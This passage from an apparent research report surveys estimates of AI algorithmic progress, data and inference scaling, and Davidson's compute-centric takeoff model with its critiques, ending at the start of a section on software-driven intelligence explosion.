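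Anson Ho largely accepted the criticism of his own 2024 estimate. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, he pointed out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At his best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models are not very different algorithmically. Scale dependence and better data would both help explain this discrepancy.

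Ho did not fully endorse the finding because he didn't want to rely too heavily on one paper with such a long extrapolation. Gains might depend on scale at some scales but not at others. He also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which a steeper scaling curve cannot explain by itself. He thought better data was a more likely reason. He called for similar experiments at larger scale, and Gundlach had told him the project was short of compute.

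### Whether scaling shaped the algorithms

A September 2026 paper by economists and AI researchers offers another explanation for the pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, is wrong. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

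Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, both on arbitrary scales. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 instead multiplies capability by 100. In the usual model, either change would have multiplied capability by ten.

But Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithms may have favoured large scale because researchers expected to scale up. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than was available, and they could not have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that made better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Past dependence on scale would then be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve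 without it.

It is hard to choose between these explanations from the historical record, because compute grew throughout. Gundlach concedes that his team tested innovations that had already proved important, which favours methods that work at scale. The speedrun is some evidence for Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion, because people who aim at small models keep finding improvements, and these are slightly larger in small models than in big ones. But 1.6-fold a year is slower than most estimates for leading models, and a hobbyist contest cannot show how fast a large company would progress with fixed compute.

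Compute can also help people find the algorithms. Forethought points out that an innovation that gains value with scale becomes easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a good one would beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000, and even a badly built one might beat it by a factor of 100. This supports Sutton's claim that methods tend to follow computation, but only for innovations that gain value with scale.

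### What remains of effective compute

Effective compute still has a clear meaning when it compares a particular run with a particular older method, provided the older method could have matched that run with enough compute. A claim that methods have become "ten times as efficient" is incomplete without the scale and the baseline.

Cotra and Davidson chose 2020 as the base year, which avoids the largest distortion because transformers were already standard, but doesn't remove the problem. Taken literally, the methods of 2020 included Kaplan's rule, which at 10^26 FLOP would call for a model with 34 trillion parameters trained on about 480 billion tokens. According to the equation from Gundlach's team, the Chinchilla split would be about 130 times as efficient. But a developer with that budget would probably have run tests and noticed the mistake, in which case the gain over "2020 methods"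 would be much smaller.

The formula that adds the growth rates of software and hardware is harder to defend, because it treats them as independent. With the exponents above, fivefold annual growth in a transformer's compute multiplies the compute an LSTM needs to match it by 9.3. The formula would attribute the remaining factor of 1.9 to software, even if nobody had a new idea that year, and this apparent progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing. A single software rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for a few years in which compute grows at its usual pace. It is much less reliable for predicting progress if governments capped training runs, or if AI systems tried to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips.

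## Data, reinforcement learning and inference: what a count of training compute leaves out

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually cover every improvement except physical compute, including better training data. Davidson treats all of these improvements as software, and lists the omission of "data/environments" among his model's limitations. Environments are the practice tasks and simulated workplaces in which a model learns by reinforcement learning. The omission matters little as long as developers can get as much good data as their chips can process.

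### More compute on the same text

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss shows what happens when they can't. At the best split between parameters and tokens, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With the fitted exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the shortage of data then accounts for 55% of the avoidable loss and the limited size of the model for 45%. If the text runs out at that point, extra compute can only pay for a larger model, which leaves the data penalty where it was:

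| Increase in compute | Avoidable loss removed, same text | Avoidable loss removed, text grows too |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 25% | 30% |
| 100× | 36% | 51% |
| 1,000× | 41% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 45% | 100% |

Without new text, the first tenfold increase in compute still works nearly as well, but even unlimited compute achieves only what a 50-fold increase would with enough text to match. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found a similar plateau, equivalent to a roughly 100-fold increase.

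"Will We Run Out of Data?", a 2024 paper from Epoch, estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. That would be enough text for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Developers who train small models on extra text to save on inference would exhaust it sooner.

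The group has revised such dates before. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and papers, and because a model can train on the same text several times.

Bengio and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. Allowing for repetition explains only a factor of two to five of the difference, so most of it probably depends on what counts as high quality. Video could add 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph.

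### Repeated and synthetic text

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study of repeated training data by Muennighoff and colleagues. Training for up to about four passes over the same text was nearly as good as training on fresh text. Further passes still brought meaningful gains until about 16, and the gains ended at 40.

More recent work suggests that too much repetition does harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In its simplest form the penalty is:

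P × R × N/U

R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. One test used 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, the best choice was ten passes with a model of 700 million parameters. Three passes with a model three times as large gave clearly better predictions.

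Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far unlimited compute could make up for scarce text. Using only 200 million tokens, they found that performance kept improving as models grew larger if weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, was set as high as 30 times its usual value. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Extrapolating their fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated a loss that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach.

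That saving is large but fixed. Kim and colleagues put annual growth at 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute. At that rate of compute growth, the text needed for balanced training doubles each year, so a fivefold saving would last a little over two years. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that reaching the best possible result can require more sequential training steps than a developer with a deadline could complete.

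Synthetic data, which AI models generate, has no such limit in principle. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that in areas such as creative writing and strategic planning, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

The quality of training text matters as well as the amount. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.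 AI companies also pay experts to write questions and example answers, and Millidge notes that two firms that supply this data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it by training models with old and new methods on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment. The researchers combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

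This supports Millidge, at least for small models. Large models may gain less from careful selection, since they have spare capacity for mediocre text and need far more text. Many improvements to architecture and training also mainly make large runs possible, so small experiments understate their value.

The separate gains from changing the text and changing the recipe don't multiply. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. A forecaster who included data as another factor in effective compute would therefore overstate progress. Gains from better data also can't continue indefinitely, because most of the newer collections are better selections from the same web pages.

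### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

DistilBERT could not exist without its teacher, BERT, and training both took about 103% of BERT's compute. Counting only the student's compute would give an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. Someone who already has the teacher does get that saving, and for anyone who must also train the teacher, the saving per student grows with the number of students. Ten students and one teacher would take 13% of BERT's compute per student, a nearly eightfold reduction. Similarly, the FLOP count of a model trained on synthetic text leaves out the compute used to train the model that generated the text.

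Distillation helps followers catch up but doesn't by itself raise the frontier, since the first model to reach a new level has no teacher at that level. Kim and colleagues found a partial exception. They distilled eight averaged models into one model an eighth of the size. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and outperformed the best result predicted for their single-model recipe at any size. A company could produce a better model this way than by training one directly, but only after training all eight teachers.

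Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the fast measured progress. Anson Ho points out in the same Epoch post that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very high rates of progress.

### What reinforcement learning gets from compute

To train a model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers have it make several attempts at each one. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reinforcement learning stage used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The compute used for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL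 for Science*, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, so the gains between them, over 18 months, came from the later stages of training.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results improve with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

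The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If the curves are right, no amount of reinforcement learning with the less precise version would reach a success rate of 0.55, so the improvement has no compute-equivalent gain at that level. But a larger base model also raised the ceiling, so extra pretraining might make up the difference.

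*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well such a fitted curve predicted performance later in training depended on the mix of training data and the subject tested. Training on mathematics improved performance in mathematics but could make other skills better or worse. On several benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems than the original model on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, which suggests that part of the gain comes from using existing strategies more often. About 13% of one trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from 16 attempts by the original model, though 16 attempts could easily miss a rare strategy.

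*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. Raising a typical score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute for inference or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. Combining this with older estimates, Ord reckons that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 times more for inference or a million times more for reinforcement learning.

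At first, reinforcement learning still improved models with little extra compute, because it started from so little. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested they were for Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In late 2025 Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would no longer come from so little extra compute.

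Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Models have kept improving. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a capability score of 166 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so they don't refute Ord.

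### Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers can also improve answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and one trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The gap in compute would be smaller, because the model with less training is probably also smaller and needs less compute per token. If both followed the Chinchilla rule, the model with less training would use less than five times as much inference compute as the other.

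In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord writes that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, this trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1% more compute to train than their base models, and that most of their headline gains needed about 30 times as much inference. A count of training compute, including one written into law, would miss that increase in inference.

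Developers who expect heavy inference should also train their models differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if a model will make many attempts at each question, it should be much smaller than the Chinchilla rule implies and be trained on much more text. Training this way saves compute at run time but uses up the stock of text faster.

### Whether counting all compute solves the problem

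A defender of the compute framing can reply that reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and long answers all use compute, as do the experiments to find which data work best. The run that produces a finished model is only part of the total, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. On this view, forecasters were right to focus on compute but should count more of it.

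Much of what a count of training compute leaves out is also compute, but adding it to the total is not enough for a forecast, because a FLOP improves performance by different amounts in different uses. Suppose a developer has spent 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and the same on reinforcement learning. Increasing either one tenfold brings the total to 1.1 × 10^27. By Ord's rates, the extra reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling inference compute, while the extra pretraining improves it about as much as a 30-fold increase in inference compute, provided there is enough text. Even if these rates are only roughly right, a forecaster needs to know how the compute was divided between uses.

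Reinforcement learning also makes total training compute harder to measure. Epoch assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pretraining. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the training time could therefore overestimate the FLOP severalfold.

Expert answers and realistic practice tasks also take human work, which more chips can't directly replace. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on the market for training data, estimates that AI companies spend roughly $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers and that this could grow more than tenfold by 2030. If models learn to produce and check this material themselves, compute will make up more of the cost of data. For now, they do this best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

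## The compute-centric model of takeoff

Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI but does not show how quickly the world would approach it. It also sets the rates of progress in chips and algorithms in advance, leaving out any help AI might give with the research. In his 2023 report, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and he let AI speed up its own development along the way.

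### What it means to automate 20% of tasks

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber does a cognitive task when working out why a pipe is leaking, but not when turning the wrench. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably use AI for it within a year of making that a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the copies of the AI needed to replace everyone who does it.

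At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson admits that this starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% would be too low, because one success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% would be too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The share is also hard to measure. In 2023 he estimated from the size of the AI market that it was below 1%.

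Both milestones describe what AI could do, and actual use might lag behind. Paul Christiano had instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* also tracks output, but prioritizes capabilities because dangerous ones could appear well before they affect economic statistics. A short takeoff would leave less time to notice warning signs or test safety methods on weaker systems. It would also give competitors less time to catch up with the leading developer.

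### The effective FLOP gap

In this framework, the distance AI must cover is an amount of effective compute. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more of it a developer needs to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with the methods of 2020, though he considers anything from one to eight possible. His evidence points in several directions:

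| Evidence | Reasoning | Suggested gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | Full automation takes about 10^36 FLOP, and 10^27 probably isn't enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 OOMs |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times more compute, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 OOMs |
| Brain size | People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain might add 120 points | About 2 OOMs |
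| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI that can easily take over a fifth of a job may need to be almost as capable as AI that can do all of it | Smaller |
| Horizon length | The first 20% of tasks may need training on seconds of experience per data point, and the rest may need months | Over 5 OOMs |

The brain-size estimate assumes that a model ten times larger needs 100 times more training compute. Davidson calls his extrapolation from IQ scores heroic.

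In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer objected to this use of the evidence. The gap depends on how widely valuable tasks range in difficulty for AI, compared with people. Brain comparisons mostly leave out this variation, because people and chimpanzees have similar kinds of brain, while AI can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at another. The reviewer therefore treated several of the estimates as lower limits and argued that Davidson should give more weight to the highest of them instead of averaging.

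This is a good objection. Davidson himself noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and tasks in the economy vary more than benchmarks do. So four orders of magnitude may be too low an estimate of the gap, unless the difficulty of automating only part of a job narrows it considerably.

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

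Davidson first worked out how long takeoff would last if people built ever better AI but never used it for anything except demonstrations. He assumed that investment would rise sharply after a "wake-up", when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Three sources of growth in effective compute would then continue throughout takeoff:

| Source | Growth after the wake-up | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
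| World spending on AI compute | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10, rising |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

Together they supply about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, once faster progress in chips is included. A fourth source is the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run. It can rise quickly, but only until it reaches a limit. If it contributes one order of magnitude, the other three must supply the rest:

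(4 − 1) OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs per year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to eight years, or an average of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If the gap were half as large, at two orders of magnitude, the slower sources would have to supply only one, and takeoff would last about two and a half years.

Effective compute has recently grown faster than this, by 10 to 30 times a year if the estimates in the *International AI Safety Report* are right. That is 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, enough to cross a gap of four in about three to four years even without help from AI. Davidson, like Cotra, deliberately assumed a slow rate of algorithmic progress. But much of the recent increase comes from growth in spending on training, which may have to slow before AI can do 20% of tasks.

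### Research and diminishing returns

The Full Takeoff Model adds AI's contribution to its own development. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where readers can run the model with their own assumptions. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, how many tasks AI can do. AI then contributes to chip research, software research and the production of goods and services, which improves chips and algorithms and increases the money available for the next training run.

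The model's first main equation relates research to progress. In simplified form, for software:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r

addition to cumulative research each year = (research effort that year)^λ

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimates it at about 1.25 for software and 5 for the price-performance of chips. If cumulative software research grows 25% a year, for example, software efficiency grows about 31% a year. The software figure is uncertain because his estimate of how fast research spending had grown was shaky.

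The exponent λ represents the penalty for working in parallel, since two teams may duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. At the website's default of 0.7, doubling the effort in a year multiplies that year's addition to cumulative research by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

If research effort stays constant, progress slows, because each doubling of cumulative research takes longer than the last. Steady progress therefore requires ever more research effort, and economists call models with this property semi-endogenous growth models. Progress can speed up if AI increases research effort quickly enough.

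### Combining people and AI

The second equation determines how much a partly automated economy or laboratory can produce. It uses a constant elasticity of substitution, a standard assumption in economics about how easily one input can replace another. Leaving out equipment, it is:

output = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, a is AI's output on each of those tasks, and h is people's output on each remaining task. ρ determines how much the slowest tasks limit total output. If ρ were 1, extra work on one task could fully replace work on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means unautomated tasks are a serious bottleneck but not an absolute one.

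Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and the people who did them move to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as much human work, so h doubles. If AI matches this new level on its own tasks, total output doubles. If AI produces ten times as much per task as people do, output rises only 4.6-fold, and even with unlimited AI it rises just eightfold. More generally, the gain with ρ at −0.5 lies between:

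1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

At 20% automation, output rises by a factor of 1.25 to about 2. At 75%, it rises by a factor of 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late. The same equation applies to research, where "output" is the research effort in the first equation.

The full model also includes tasks that only equipment can do. In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments. Davidson guesses that if unlimited copies of an AI did all cognitive work but nobody built more machines, world output would rise about sixfold and progress in chip research would speed up about a hundredfold. He calls these guesses wild, and the evidence behind them is weak.

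### What the simulations found

The Full Takeoff Model also includes bottlenecks that the simpler calculation omits. Its best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years without help from AI and about five years with it. In Davidson's simulations, software progress accelerates as full automation approaches, with efficiency typically doubling every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away and every 0.2 years when it is one year away.

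He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. These are the results for runs that reach full automation by 2100:

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, whole economy | Years from 20% to 100%, AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The median is shorter than the best-guess scenario's five years partly because the typical gap is smaller, at 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson replaced some simulations with wide gaps because they implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Takeoff lasts longer in AI research because that work may be easier to automate, so AI would reach the 20% mark earlier, while progress was still slower.

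Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than the date he gives for Bio Anchors, although both models use nearly the same distribution of compute requirements. His 2053 date for Bio Anchors is a year later than Cotra's own median. In his best-guess scenario, help from early AI brings full automation forward by about six years and higher spending by about two. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports another set of simulations with a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, so the exact figures are only rough.

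Davidson's own forecast has the same median takeoff of three years but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He also expected AI to go from full automation to superintelligence in under a year, mainly through better software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) later modelled software-driven progress separately.

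### Why easier AI would mean a faster takeoff

If human-level AI is easier to build, it will arrive sooner and takeoff will probably be shorter. Davidson gives two reasons for the shorter takeoff. First, if the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP of effective compute without producing AI that could do 20% of tasks, and full automation needs 10^29, then the gap between 20% and full automation must be less than two orders of magnitude. Second, the largest run would probably still be using a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cross much of the gap by buying or renting more. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

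If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, however, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. A wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so it starts helping with research earlier. This is partly why much larger requirements delay full automation less in Davidson's model than in Cotra's:

| FLOP for full automation (2020 methods) | Gap | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date |
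|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

The comparison somewhat understates the difference, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is a lower bar than automating all cognitive work.

Takeoff could be fast partly because developers can quickly devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. They may already be using up this room for growth. In 2023 Davidson thought the share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, with room for only one or two by 2030. Epoch thinks the leading companies may take up much more of the world's chip supply within a few years. If they do so before AI can automate 20% of tasks, there will be less room for a sudden increase during takeoff.

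### Omissions

Davidson thought leaving out training data could make his estimates wrong in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can get more. Algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar were already doubling every one to three years, but the stock of good data was not, so a data shortage would probably make takeoff slower.

In the model, people also start using each new AI as soon as it exists, and workers move to other tasks as soon as AI replaces them. Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research than elsewhere because it faces fewer regulations and has no customers to win over. He tried to allow for some of the delay by using a smaller gap, but *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that a smaller gap cannot represent a delay that stays at several months. Explosive growth is possible only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards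 zero.

Training time is one such delay. In the median simulation, software efficiency doubles about every ten weeks near the end of takeoff, which is less time than it took to train GPT-4. A developer would have to either start new runs before the old ones finished or find improvements that did not require training a model from scratch.

Capabilities in the model improve smoothly with effective compute, so a sudden breakthrough would make takeoff faster. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The reviewer was more worried about this and would not have been shocked if a new prompting trick or architecture had led to full automation within a few years. The reasoning models of 2024 came from a change of roughly this kind and noticeably sped up progress, but there has been no such leap so far.

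The reviewer also doubted that gains from hardware and software simply multiply, citing an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over an older network grew with compute. The reviewer calculated that a forecast from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP could miss a factor of about 150 from that one change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar pattern. Improvements that grow with compute would bring full automation closer but make progress harder to predict.

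Investment is another weak point, because Davidson set its growth by hand instead of deriving it from what companies would find profitable. A later model, *GATE* (2025), includes the cost of quickly expanding chip production and other capital. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE*, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how companies could earn money from automation and spend it on more chip factories.

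### Kannegieter's arguments for longer timelines

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect later dates. He accepted the basic feedback loop but thought several obstacles would slow it. Some of these obstacles would mainly delay the start of takeoff rather than lengthen it.

Kannegieter's first concern was data. AI-generated text could degrade the web pages that developers train on, and copyright lawsuits and publishers' restrictions could remove some of the best sources. One commenter thought a lack of better algorithms limited progress more than data did, but Kannegieter replied that good examples were already scarce in robotics and specialist knowledge.

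He also argued that no amount of compute would give models of the 2020 type the common sense needed for jobs where mistakes are dangerous. His evidence was a puzzle benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, on which the best program scored 31% and people averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date, since a model at GPT-5's level on Epoch's capability index should score about 72%. Reliability in rare situations is a more lasting concern, because a company may need an AI to be right nearly every time before it can do without a person checking the work.

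Kannegieter's third argument was that automating half of all tasks might not double economic output. He imagined a trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, and a program that costs almost nothing and brings in $140,000. The bank would make more profit with the program, but total output would fall unless the trader found other work worth at least $10,000 a year. Kannegieter accepted in reply to Davidson that investment in AI could still rise if it took a larger share of the economy. The objection also matters less for takeoff than it first appears, because the acceleration comes mainly from automating research.

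The fourth obstacle was a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that losing TSMC would delay progress by about 20 months. A commenter expected the risk to matter less after about five years, as the United States built more chip factories.

His last argument was about the penalty for parallel research, λ. A 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu had estimated it at 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning, far below the website's default of 0.7. If AI labour increased research effort a thousandfold, the amount added to cumulative research each year would rise about 126-fold with λ at 0.7, but only twofold with λ at 0.1. Kannegieter found that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 on the website's best-guess settings.

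But he changed only this number. If the penalty is that severe, past increases in research effort must have added much less to cumulative research, so the returns r must be higher to explain the progress researchers have measured. Higher returns would offset part of the delay. A commenter added that doubling each researcher's speed with AI differs from hiring twice as many people, because it does not create more teams duplicating each other's work. The penalty should then be smaller, at least while AI mainly assists human researchers. It is less clear how much the penalty would apply to millions of AI copies working at once.

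## Whether software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson's forecast of superintelligence within a year of full automation relied mainly on better software. More computing power requires new factories, data centres and power stations, but better software can run on chips that already exist. If AI systems took over AI research, each software improvement would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would then look for the next improvement. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop kept speeding up while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

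### Returns to software research

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to software R&D (r), the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

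One doubling of software then takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in all the research ever done, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But when AI does the work, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce. So:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and software grows at a steady exponential rate. The table starts from a doubling time of one month, which Eth and Davidson chose for illustration:

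| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 150 days | 74 days |

With r at 3, the formula implies infinitely many further doublings within about eight more days, so it must fail at some point. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. By their estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up, and the largest training runs of early 2025 already used close to a hundred times as many.

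Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. A 32-fold gain in ten months is roughly what Eth and Davidson thought the best systems were achieving each year from better hardware and software combined, and in this scenario the AI could already do all AI research. Their calculation ignores the penalty for parallel work. Including it would bring both the slowing and the accelerating paths closer to steady growth.

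### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for automated researchers. Existing estimates use human research, and compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, for example, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, so r is roughly 4. Eth and Davidson collected several such figures, mostly from Epoch, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists a later one for language models:

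| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

The figures for image recognition and language models are the most relevant, and both are above 1. Eth and Davidson think such figures are too low because they leave out post-training and improvements that let AI do new things. Including each of these might double r, so their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. But both adjustments are guesses, and without them the evidence for an explosion is fairly weak.

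The estimates also depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, which is uncertain. Anson Ho points out in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that some of them assume efficiency gains of threefold a year, while his own best guess is tenfold. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, using the tenfold figure would roughly double it. Research effort is just as hard to measure, because it includes compute for experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute have all grown about threefold a year, which makes r exactly 1.

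### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

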